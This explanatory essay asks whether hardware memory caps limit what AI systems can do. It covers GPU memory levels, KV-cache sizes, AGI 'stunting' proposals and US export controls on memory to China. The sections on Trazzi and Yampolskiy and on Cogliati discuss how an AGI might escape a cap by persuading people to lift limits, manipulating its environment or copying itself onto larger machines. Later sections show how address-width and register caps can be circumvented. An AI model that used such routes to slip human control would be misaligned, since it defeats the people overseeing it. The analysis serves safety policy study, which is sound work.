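# Whether capping a computer's memory limits what an AI system can do

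## The memory in a computer and what an AI model keeps in it

A memory cap is a hardware limit on how much memory of a given kind an AI system can use. Some writers on AI safety have proposed such caps to keep AI systems within safe bounds. The idea is based on the fact that a program can only work on data the computer can access. But a computer has several memories, the largest nearly a million times the size of the smallest. A language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) keeps several things in them, so the effect of a cap depends on which memory it limits and what the model kept there.

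### The levels of memory

A processor computes on values in its registers, which are storage slots inside the processor that each hold a value currently in use. Most other data has to be moved into registers first. Fast memory is expensive and takes up room on the chip, so engineers build computers with a little very fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits and progressively larger, slower memories further away. Each level of memory has a size, a memory bandwidth (how many bytes per second can move between it and the processor), and a latency (the delay before the first byte arrives).

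This section uses the DGX B300, a server from the chip designer NVIDIA, as its example. The server contains eight GPUs, chips that do many thousands of calculations at once and perform most of the computation in AI. Each GPU consists of many identical compute blocks. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200*, which reports independent measurements of a closely related chip, puts the number of active blocks at 148. According to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, each block has 65,536 registers of 32 bits, or 256 KB, and a single thread can use at most 255 of them. Another 256 KB per block serves as shared memory, which the programmer manages, and as a first-level cache, which automatically keeps copies of recently used data. In this generation, each block also has 256 KB of "tensor memory", which works like an extra set of registers for the units that multiply matrices.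 All the blocks share a second-level cache of 126 MB.

These are the on-chip memories. Over 148 blocks they add up to roughly 237 MB, less than a thousandth of the next level, accelerator memory. This is the GPU's main memory, and it sits beside the processor in the same package. NVIDIA lists it at 288 GB and 8 TB/s on the B300 chip. The next levels are host memory, which belongs to the ordinary processors that run the server, and then disk. NVIDIA's guide to the DGX B300 lists 2 TB of host memory, expandable to 4 TB, and eight data drives of 3.84 TB each.

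| Level | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 256 KB per block, about 37 MB per GPU | the fastest level |
| Tensor memory | 256 KB per block, about 37 MB per GPU | comparable to registers |
| Shared memory and first-level cache | 256 KB per block, about 37 MB per GPU | latency about 20 ns |
| Second-level cache | 126 MB per GPU | up to 21 TB/s, latency about 150 ns |
| Accelerator memory | 288 GB per GPU, 2.3 TB per server | 8 TB/s per GPU |
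| Host memory | 2 to 4 TB per server | 128 GB/s into each GPU |
| Disk | about 31 TB per server | slower again |

*On-chip sizes and speeds are for the B200 generation of the chip; the rest are for the B300.*

Speed drops sharply between accelerator memory and host memory. A GPU reaches host memory through a link that carries 256 GB/s in both directions combined, so data comes in at no more than 128 GB/s, about a sixtieth of the speed of the GPU's own memory.

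NVIDIA has since started shipping a newer generation, Vera Rubin, in which accelerator memory still has far more bandwidth than host memory. NVIDIA lists 1.5 TB of host memory at 1.2 TB/s for the eight-GPU version. Its accelerator memory comes to 2 TB at 130 TB/s, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. In the larger rack version, each GPU still has 288 GB, as on the B300, but the bandwidth has risen from 8 to 19.2 TB/s. A new GPU could therefore stay within a cap set in gigabytes but exceed one set in bytes per second. Capacity figures also need care, because NVIDIA lists eight B300 chips at 2.3 TB in one document and 2.1 TB in another.

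A computer's address width also matters for caps. Every memory cell has a numbered address, and the address width is the number of bits in that number, which determines how many cells a program can name directly. With *n* bits there are 2ⁿ addresses, so if each cell holds one byte, 32 bits can address about 4.3 billion bytes (4.3 GB), and each further bit doubles that amount. Naming every byte of the accelerator memory in a DGX B300 takes 42 bits. With 64 bits, a program could name about 18 billion billion bytes, far more than any server contains.

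### What a language model stores

Most of a model's knowledge and skill is in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Weights are also called parameters, and "4B" in a model's name means it has four billion of them. Their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a common precision, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB.

Quantization means storing weights (or other numbers in the model) with fewer bits each. At 4 bits, the same 70 billion parameters take about 35 GB. The rounding introduces small errors, and quantization methods differ mainly in how they keep those errors from making the model's output worse.

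A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but not storage, because the next token may need different weights, so the system has to keep all of them somewhere. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that compares AI hardware, lists the Chinese mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at 1.3 TB in 16-bit form and 336 GB in 4-bit form. Even the 4-bit version is too large for the memory of one B300 chip, though two chips could hold it.

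While the model runs, it also produces activations, the intermediate results that each layer of the network passes to the next. When a model is only answering questions, the system can overwrite these once the next layer has used them. Activations take up little memory compared with the rest, and published memory budgets often leave them out.

The KV cache is another matter. To write the next token, the model has to take earlier tokens into account, and it does this through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, every token gets a "key", a list of numbers that later tokens can match against, and a "value", a list of numbers that carries the token's content. The model compares the newest token with all the stored keys and mixes the values according to how well they match. Keys and values of old tokens don't change, so the system stores them instead of computing them again at every step.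 That store is the KV cache, and its size follows from the design of the model:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Attention runs in several parallel "heads", each with its own way of comparing tokens. The KV heads are the sets of keys and values that the model keeps, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

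*Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes for Qwen3-4B, a small open model that "reasons" by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. Its weights at 4 bits take 2.49 GB. Four billion weights at half a byte each would take only 2 GB, but the researchers left some parts at 16 bits, including the table that turns tokens into numbers, and stored a 16-bit scale factor for every group of 128 quantized weights.

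The model has 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and its cache stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes up 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. An answer of 32,000 tokens needs 4.72 billion bytes, or about 4.4 GB in the binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes) used in the paper's tables; Kim and colleagues report 4.42 GB. The cache for an answer of this length is about 1.8 times as large as the model's weights.

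The ratio of cache to weights varies a lot. The formula for cache size doesn't include the number of parameters, so the 0.6B and 1.7B versions of Qwen3, which have the same number of layers and heads, need the same amount of cache. For the 0.6B model at 4 bits, a 30,000-token answer needs 3.20 GB of cache, while the weights take 0.50 GB. For the 32B model, the figures are 7.32 GB of cache and 18.01 GB of weights. If the 32B model writes sixteen such answers at once, they share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache, for a total of 117 GB of cache. Most of a memory budget can therefore go to the text a model is writing rather than to the model itself.

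### What training adds

Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the system has to change the weights rather than only read them. The system runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient. The gradient has one number per weight, showing how the error would change if that weight changed. The system also has to keep many of the activations until this backward pass uses them.

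Training also takes memory for the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimizers store running averages from earlier steps, called optimizer states. Adam, a very common choice, stores two averages per weight. If every number took 16 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 16 GB for weights, 16 GB for gradients and 32 GB for the averages, a total of 64 GB before counting activations. Many training set-ups store the averages at higher precision, which raises the total.

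CodeSOTA gives a rough rule of thumb that fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, takes three to four times more memory than running the model. Methods that change only a few weights need less. Still, some caps would leave a machine able to run a model but unable to train it in the ordinary way.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model works in two phases that load the hardware differently. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can process them together, fetching a block of weights once and applying it to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The GPU therefore does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches, and the speed of its arithmetic units usually limits how fast prefill runs.

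In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time and can't start on a token until it has the previous one. For every token, the GPU has to read all the weights in use and the whole KV cache, and it does very little arithmetic with each number. Even the small Qwen3-4B at 4 bits is about twenty times too large for the on-chip second-level cache, so the GPU has to read the weights from accelerator memory again for each token. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits the speed.

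Near the end of its 32,000-token answer, Qwen3-4B needs 2.49 GB of weights and 4.42 GB of cache for each new token. Reading this much data at 8 TB/s takes about 0.9 milliseconds, so one B300 chip can generate at most about 1,100 tokens a second at that point. Real systems are slower.

Kim and colleagues' timings are consistent with this. On an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, the 14B version of Qwen3 took 137.7 seconds to write 6,000 tokens with 16-bit weights, or about 44 tokens a second. With 4-bit weights it wrote 10,000 tokens in 130.1 seconds, or about 77 a second. Their kind of quantization saves no arithmetic, since the GPU has to convert the weights back before multiplying, so the speed-up came from moving fewer bytes. The weights shrank to about a third of their original size but the speed less than doubled, so moving weights was not the only thing taking time.

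A simulation supports the same conclusion. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, modelled an A100 and slowed its memory clock to an eighth of its normal speed. Performance on a calculation typical of decode fell by 68%. It would have fallen by 87.5% if it depended only on memory bandwidth.

A busy server writes answers for many users together. Each pass through the weights then produces a token for every user, so speed depends less on memory and more on arithmetic. The caches can't be shared this way, because each user's answer has its own.

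### Slower, worse or impossible

Ma and colleagues note that an operator with throttled hardware can either wait longer for the same output or keep up the pace with a weaker model. They count both as a loss of capability. When judging a memory cap, it is better to separate the two and use "capability" to mean which tasks a system can complete, and how well, given enough time. Slowing a system down can be very useful, for instance if it gives people time to step in, but the system may still finish the task.

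Qwen3-4B's weights and cache take up 6.91 GB. If a cap limits accelerator memory to 4 GB but doesn't limit host memory, the system can keep the remaining 2.91 GB in host memory and fetch it for every token, which is called offloading. Over a 128 GB/s link, this takes roughly 25 milliseconds per token, compared with about one millisecond on the uncapped chip. The cap makes the task slower but doesn't change the answer.

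If the 4 GB cap covers every kind of memory in the machine, and the machine can't use outside storage, 1.51 GB remains after the weights are loaded, enough cache for about 11,000 tokens. Once that cache is full, the operator can stop the model's reasoning, delete old cache entries or store them with fewer bits. Kim and colleagues found that any of these can reduce accuracy, so the cap can make the result worse.

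Even this loss is partly a choice, because an operator could keep only the text of the answer, which is tiny, and have the model recompute the keys and values for every new token, one layer at a time. One layer's share of the cache for 32,000 tokens is about 131 MB, which fits easily. The model would eventually produce the full-length answer, but so slowly that few people would tolerate it.

A computer with a total of 2 GB can't run Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, even slowly, because the weights don't fit anywhere. Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits takes 1.26 GB, so it does fit, and it may be good enough for the task. A cap makes a task impossible only if nothing that fits under the cap can do it, however long it runs. Establishing that is much harder than checking the size of a file.

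## Stating the cap: what has been proposed or enacted, and what it should prevent

No one can judge a cap until its proponents state which memory it covers, how much it allows and what it should prevent. The goal matters as much as the number, because a limit that delays a rival's data centres by a year may satisfy an export official but does nothing to address the fear that a single program could escape human control.

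### Holding an AI system at human level

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "stunting" to limiting an AI system's mental abilities or the information it gets, for example by running it on hardware that is slow or short of memory. He classed stunting as a "capability control" method, meaning one that restricts what a system can do rather than shaping its goals. Bostrom proposed no figure for the limits. He argued that a mildly stunted system may still be clever enough to find a way around them, while a severely stunted one would be safe but too weak to do the work people wanted from advanced AI.

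Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) gave specific figures for a memory cap in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They wanted to limit artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can) to be at most as capable as an average person. A shorter version, *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), in the journal *Patterns*, repeats the memory figures.

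They suggested about 10 megabits (1.25 MB) of long-term storage and called anything over 10 "Gb" unsafe. Short-term memory would hold two or three 64-bit pointers, or 16 to 24 bytes. A pointer is an address, so this memory would store only the locations of up to three items in long-term storage. They also wanted to limit bandwidth so that the system would retrieve data more slowly than a person does, but they gave no figure because they found it hard to estimate how fast a brain retrieves anything.

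The short-term figure combines two sources. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Santosh Vempala modeled human calculation with a short-term memory and a long-term memory that is slow to write to but quick to read from when given the right pointer. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can keep about seven items in mind, plus or minus two. Trazzi and Yampolskiy didn't explain how they turned five to nine items into two or three pointers.

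The 10-megabit figure has a weaker basis. Trazzi and Yampolskiy credited it to Alan Turing as a practical amount of storage for passing his test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. But in the passage they quoted, Turing wrote that he would be surprised if the test needed more than 10⁹ bits, which is a hundred times larger. He then added that engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ bits, or 10 megabits, with 1950 technology.

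One proposal for capping memory bases its upper limit on the size of Wikipedia. The compressed text of the English edition took up about 12 Gb at the time, and the reasoning was that a system with an offline copy would be superintelligent in the sense of having direct access to so much knowledge. This is a poor measure of danger, since anyone can carry the same encyclopedia on a phone without becoming much more capable.

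It is also unclear whether "Gb" here means gigabits or gigabytes, so the 10 Gb limit could be 1.25 GB or 10 GB. Trazzi and Yampolskiy calculated that storing the 10¹⁵ bits of a human brain would cost about $50,000 at $0.05 per Gb. Their calculation treats Gb as gigabits, but the source they cited gives the price per gigabyte, which is eight gigabits, so the correct total is about $6,000. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fits into 10 GB at 4 bits along with the cache for a 32,000-token answer, but it would not fit into 1.25 GB because its weights alone take about 2.5 GB.

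The 24-byte limit on short-term memory can't apply to a language model. Qwen3-4B's KV cache, for example, grows by about 6,000 times that amount with every token. Trazzi and Yampolskiy instead had in mind a machine that would use neural networks to emulate the parts of a brain and connect them. They acknowledged that their proposal covers only the case where this approach produces AGI before any other does. They also conceded that it may be impossible to build a generally intelligent system that obeys such tight limits.

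They also did not expect hardware limits to be enough. Following Bostrom, they distinguished a system that thinks like a person but much faster from one that thinks better than any person. Limits on memory and processing are meant to reduce speed, and a system slowed to a human pace could still reason better than people do. They therefore assumed that developers would add limits in software. The system would be unable to rewrite its own code or buy computing power online. It would also have some human biases built in, such as the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long things will take), which they hoped would stop it from planning a takeover.

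One part of this argument is circular. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argued that the system couldn't talk people into removing its limits because, with only human intelligence, it would lack superhuman powers of persuasion. This assumes that the limits already hold it at human level. Persuasion also doesn't have to be superhuman to work, since ordinary people often talk each other into breaking rules.

### Making the computer too small for AGI

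In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati started from the computer instead of the brain and asked how small a computer must be so that no program running on it could be a dangerous AGI. The aim is to prevent an AGI from becoming independent of the people who run it.

The thresholds come from real machines. Cogliati rated the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 KiB of memory (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), as almost certainly safe. The Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer with 8 MiB, was rated probably safe, at least against someone creating an AGI by accident. Cogliati rated the Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer with 4 GiB, as unknown, and IBM's Watson, which had 16 TiB in 2011, as probably dangerous. A later estimate, more cautious about the middle of the range, was that 64 KiB of total storage would definitely be low enough and 2 MiB very likely would be. The ratings also account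 for processing speed, which rises from 25,000 calculations a second on the Commodore to 80 trillion on Watson, so they aren't limits on memory alone.

The case for a 64 KiB cap rests on estimates of how much memory an escape would take. In Cogliati's analysis, an AGI could escape by manipulating people, the physical environment or other computers. Manipulating people takes fluent language, and an adult vocabulary of 20,000 words doesn't fit into 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) without compression. Even a list of 10,000 common words takes 75,880 bytes. Manipulating the environment takes some ability to simulate it. If a program describes each particle by three vectors of three numbers, at 4 bytes per number, each particle takes 36 bytes and a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 particles takes 36,000. Storing the cube at the start and end of the simulation takes 72,000 bytes, which also exceeds the cap.

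Cogliati suspected that the language argument also holds at 512 KiB. If a program represents each word with 100 one-byte numbers, which is modest for language software, only about 5,000 words fit. SHRDLU, a conversational program from around 1970, fit in that much memory, but it knew fewer than 500 words and could talk only about toy blocks.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't cover the third escape route. Taking over other computers doesn't require fluent conversation or a simulation of physics, and tiny computer viruses have done it for decades. A virus is not an AGI, but a program that copies itself onto a larger machine is no longer subject to the cap, so the argument works only for a computer without a network connection. Cogliati accepted this and applied the strongest claim to unconnected machines.

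The argument for a cap of 8 MiB is that programmers have had machines of this size for about half a century, and nobody has made an AGI on one. Cogliati added that a fruit fly's brain, with about 50 million connections between its neurons, has a similar amount of memory, and evolution has not produced general intelligence at that size. This is reasonable evidence that nobody will make an AGI on such a machine by accident. It is much weaker evidence that no AGI program could fit on one, because for most of those decades nobody knew how to build a modern language model, and someone could now develop a program on a large machine and then shrink it.

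The most useful part of Cogliati's proposal for anyone drafting a cap may be its account of what counts as memory, which is more careful than most. A cap has to include any disk that the program controls, because the program can use it as slow memory. A cassette player that works only when a person presses a button adds little. Registers count too, especially the wide ones that modern processors use to handle many numbers at once. Storage that a program can write only once is safer than the same amount of rewritable storage. The calculations also assume an ordinary processor, and a computer with 64 KiB of memory could do much more if the manufacturer built a language model into the circuits. People can also connect many permitted computers to make one that exceeds the cap, so Cogliati suggested setting any legal limit at least a thousand times below the level thought to be dangerous.

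*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* argues that a lower cap could be more dangerous than a higher one. An AGI that avoids harming others probably needs more hardware than one that doesn't care, because it has extra work to do, such as figuring out which atoms other beings are already using. If a cap fell between the two requirements, the only AGI anyone could build would be a harmful one.

A commenter objected that the gap hardly matters, because people who don't know how to make an AGI ethical have almost no chance of producing an ethical one. Another pointed out that better techniques could narrow the gap. Cogliati replied that the two minimums are physical constants, though unknown ones, and agreed that things would be different once people knew how to build an ethical AGI. The argument's strength depends on the odds of getting an ethical AGI by luck. If those odds are tiny, as the first commenter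 thought, a cap that falls in the gap sacrifices little.

The same post mentions hardware limits suggested by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns about superintelligent AI. MIRI's limits cover how many calculations a chip can do each second and how finely its manufacturer can etch it, but not memory.

### Limiting the memory that China can buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some of the rules apply specifically to memory. These rules are the only limits discussed here that have had legal force. They are meant to slow Chinese military and AI development, a much narrower purpose than that of the other limits. Nobody claims that the permitted chips are too small for a dangerous system.

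The first of these rules covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips and serves as the accelerator memory in nearly all advanced AI chips for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send HBM to China if its "memory bandwidth density" is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This figure is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area, so a stack of 100 square millimetres needs a licence if its bandwidth is above 200 GB/s. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold.

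The Bureau used bandwidth density instead of plain bandwidth so that chip designers couldn't get around the rule by using more but smaller stacks. By default, it refuses licences for buyers headquartered in China. An exception covers stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, under conditions meant to ensure that each one goes straight to an approved use.

This rule limits bandwidth but not capacity, so it allows a very large but slow memory. It applies only to HBM sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, other rules apply, and these depend on how much arithmetic the processor can do. The Bureau aimed to slow China's efforts to produce its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. It reasoned that a fast processor can't work at full speed if memory doesn't supply data quickly enough.

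In April 2025 the government turned to complete chips. It began to require a licence for the H20, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with the earlier limits on arithmetic and had been able to sell to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. NVIDIA (2025) reported this to investors in a filing that gives no numerical thresholds. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Fortune (2025), the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308.

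The focus on bandwidth made technical sense because running a model to answer users depends mostly on bandwidth, so a chip that is slow at arithmetic can still do it well. Reuters' *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* describes the H20 as slower than NVIDIA's other chips at training models but competitive with some of them at answering users.

In July 2025 the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce. NVIDIA still had no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter it reported the following month, according to Paoli's *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* (2025).

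Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the Bureau reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip is below two limits. The first is a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 GB/s, which covers all the main memory attached to the chip, whether or not it is in the same package. The second is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000, a measure of arithmetic speed adjusted for how many bits each number has. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions, while the B300, with 8,000 GB/s, exceeds the bandwidth limit.

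Exporters have to report how much memory is packaged with the chip, and an independent laboratory checks the figure, but the rule doesn't limit the amount. It does limit exports to China, where the chips a company sends can have at most half the total processing performance of its US sales of the same chip. Without some limit on quantity, buyers could easily make up for a cap on each chip's bandwidth by using more chips, since two chips just under the cap can together read almost 13,000 GB/s.

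The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, does not limit memory. It targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 570 chips at the January ceiling. The rule does not cover HBM sold on its own.

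### What followed for Chinese developers

The HBM controls appear to have had some of the intended effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary main memory, is reportedly making an early run of HBM3E, the generation used in the B300. Huawei ships HBM of its own design but doesn't disclose who makes it. The rest of CXMT's business is booming, so the shortage is specific to fast, stacked memory.

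Even here, it's hard to say how much the ban on HBM sales contributed. The same 2024 rule restricted the machines that etch the essential vertical connections through HBM's stacked chips. CXMT also can't get the most advanced lithography machines. China might therefore be short of domestic HBM even if foreign companies could still sell HBM there.

Easing the rules on H200-class chips had a limited effect. By May 2026 the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but NVIDIA hadn't delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Several large internet companies later received about 10,000 chips each, but by November around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Chinese government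 was holding back imports because it wanted companies to use domestic chips. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

Chinese models meanwhile stayed fairly close to the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Between January and late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one. Epoch measured each day's gap from the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the older leader.

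This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the US, but Chinese companies made many of the strongest open models. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The true gap may be larger than the average. Epoch noted that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open one.

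These gaps don't isolate the effect of limiting memory, because the US also restricted processing speed, and had done so for longer. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model with about 10²⁵ calculations, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. That difference could explain a lag of several months even without a limit on memory.

The restrictions also didn't fully block access to the hardware. Chinese orders for the H20 rose in early 2025, perhaps because buyers expected a ban, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). Reports from late 2026, including IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*, describe restricted memory and chips reaching China illegally. Companies that rented foreign data centres could also use chips they couldn't import.

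Timing doesn't help to separate the causes. Epoch's previous estimate of the gap, three months, was an average over January 2023 to October 2025. That period includes almost two years before the HBM rule and most of a year after it, so the rise from three months to four doesn't show how the gap changed after the rule.

More basically, the Chinese experience can't settle what a memory cap would do because none of the US rules limited how many gigabytes a Chinese AI system could use. A developer could still add ordinary memory, connect more chips or wait longer for an answer. The rules therefore provide a little evidence about a cap on bandwidth, mixed with the effects of many other factors, and almost none about the capacity caps that Cogliati or Trazzi and Yampolskiy had in mind.

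| Proposal or rule | Memory covered | Size | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's stunting (2014) | Hardware memory in general | No figure | Limit the system's mental abilities |
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy, short-term limit | Working memory, including RAM | Two or three 64-bit pointers (16 to 24 bytes) | Keep processing at a human pace |
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy, long-term limit | Storage | About 10 megabits (1.25 MB); over 10 "Gb" unsafe | Keep an AGI at or below human level |
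| Cogliati's thresholds | All memory, including registers and any disk the program controls | 64 KiB almost certainly safe; 8 MiB probably safe, later 2 MiB very likely; 4 GiB unknown | Prevent an AGI from gaining independence |
| US rule of December 2024 | HBM sold separately | Licence needed above 2 GB/s per mm²; no limit on capacity | Slow China's production of AI chips |
| US licence requirement of April 2025 | Memory of the H20 and similar chips | Licence needed at the H20's bandwidth; no limit on capacity | Keep the chips out of Chinese supercomputers |
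| US rule of January 2026 | All main memory attached to a chip | Case-by-case review below 6,500 GB/s; capacity reported but not limited | Allow some sales while keeping the US ahead |

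## If the cap falls on registers, address width or on-chip memory

If a computer has a large memory, capping its registers or address width mostly changes how often data has to move. A processor can only compute on what its registers hold and can only fetch what it can address, so a tighter cap means more transfers, but the machine can still finish the same calculations. The same is true of a cap on caches and other on-chip memory, although there the slowdown can be severe.

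### Computing with two registers

The extreme case is a counter machine, a theoretical computer whose only memory is a few registers, each holding a whole number of any size. It can add one to a register, subtract one, jump to another instruction if a register contains zero, and stop. In the 1960s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proved that two such registers are enough for any computation a computer can do, given unlimited time.

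The proof starts from the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any algorithm by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. If the symbols are 0 and 1, cutting the tape where the machine is reading leaves two binary numbers, each with its last digit nearest the cut. Each number can be held in its own register. To add a 0 to the end of a number, the counter machine doubles it. To add a 1, it doubles the number and adds one. To remove the last digit, it halves the number and keeps the remainder. Moving along the tape means removing the last digit of one number and putting it at the end of the other.

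The machine can do all of this by counting. To double a number, it repeatedly subtracts one from the register holding it and adds two to a spare register, until the first reaches zero. That makes three registers in total. To manage with two, Minsky packed the three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* into one register as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ and kept the other as the spare. Doubling the packed register adds one to *a*, and dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder exactly when *b* is zero.

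This is absurdly slow. If one side of the tape holds 64 digits, the number can reach 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and doubling it takes that many rounds of counting. With two registers the number becomes an exponent, so even ten digits of tape can push the packed register above 10³⁰⁰. A two-register machine also needs its input in a special code, without which it can't even square a number.

Real registers have a fixed width, whereas each of the few registers in Minsky's machine can hold a number of any size. An ordinary PC processor has sixteen 64-bit general-purpose registers, which hold 128 bytes in total, and it could do very little with no other storage. Minsky's result shows that the number of registers alone doesn't determine what a machine can compute, but it doesn't apply to a computer whose total storage is tiny.

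A few fixed-width registers backed by a large memory are much more practical. If a program needs 32 registers and the processor has only three, a programmer can set aside 32 memory cells to stand in for the original registers. A typical instruction then becomes four: load two values, combine them and store the result. The program runs several times slower but gives the same output. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's short-term limit of two or three 64-bit pointers would therefore achieve little if engineers applied it only to a processor's registers.

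### Addresses that are too short

A processor with 16-bit addresses can refer to 65,536 bytes. Computer makers ran into this limit in the 1970s and got around it with bank switching. They added a latch, a small circuit outside the processor that stores one or more bits, and used those bits to select which bank of memory responds to an address. When a program changes the latch, the same addresses refer to different memory cells. One bit selects between two banks, and each further bit doubles the number of banks.

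Cromemco, an early maker of microcomputers, supported eight banks of 64 KB. The Commodore 64, which Cogliati rated almost certainly safe, used bank switching to provide a full 64 KB of ordinary memory alongside built-in software and device controls.

The technique makes programming more tedious, but it doesn't limit the total amount of memory. A program has to keep track of which bank holds which data, and the switching code has to stay visible whichever bank is active. Moving a record between banks can require copying it twice, first into the shared area and then to the destination.

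The extra hardware doesn't have to come from the computer's manufacturer, either. The Atari 2600 games console could address only 4 KB of a cartridge, so makers of later cartridges built the switching circuits into the cartridge itself. To enforce a cap on address width, a regulator would have to check everything that people can plug into the memory connections.

A 32-bit address can reach only 4 GB of memory. Intel introduced Physical Address Extension to let computers with its x86 processors, the family used in most PCs, use more. These processors already translated a program's addresses into physical addresses, using page tables that record where each page of the program's data sits in memory. Intel widened the table entries from 32 to 64 bits, which left room for longer physical addresses. With 36-bit physical addresses, a computer could use 64 GB, although its programs still used 32-bit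 addresses.

Each program could address only 4 GB at a time, but different programs could use different parts of the memory. Microsoft also let Windows programs use the same range of addresses for different parts of a larger memory at different times.

This arrangement would suit a language model well, because the model goes through its layers in the same order for every token. The 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would fill about 33 windows of 4 GB. The program would switch windows 33 times per token and read billions of bytes between switches, so switching would take almost no time compared with reading. A cap on address width restricts memory only if the hardware has no latches, page tables or other means of changing what an address refers to. Capping the memory itself would be simpler than ruling all of these out.

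### What more registers are good for

Designers keep adding registers because the processor can use a value in a register without fetching it from memory. A compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into processor instructions, tries to keep all the values in current use in registers. If they don't all fit, it adds instructions that store some of them in memory and load them again later, which is called register spilling.

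The first x86 processors, in 1978, had eight general-purpose registers. Later ones had sixteen, and an Intel extension called APX raises the number to 32. In Intel's simulation of a standard set of test programs, code compiled for APX contained 10% fewer loads from memory and over 20% fewer stores. These figures are projections from a prototype, not measurements on finished chips. By the same figures, cutting a processor from 32 registers to 16 would add about 11% to its loads and at least 25% to its stores. Many of the extra loads and stores would reach only the first-level cache, which is fast, so programs would probably slow down by less than those percentages.

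According to HotHardware's *Intel Nova Lake CPUs To Hit Desktops First With AVX-512*, Intel's Nova Lake desktop processors support APX, but developers also have to recompile a program before it gains anything from the extra registers.

GPUs have far more registers, about 9.7 million on a B200, but each compute block divides its 65,536 among many threads. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 64 groups of 32 threads per block, or 2,048 threads, which leaves only 32 registers for each thread. A block can hold only 256 threads if each uses the maximum of 255 registers.

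The number of threads matters because a GPU makes up for slow memory by having each block work on one group of threads while another waits for data. If a cap shrank the register file (all of a block's registers together), programmers would have to either run fewer threads, which would leave the block idle more often, or give each thread fewer registers, which would cause more spilling.

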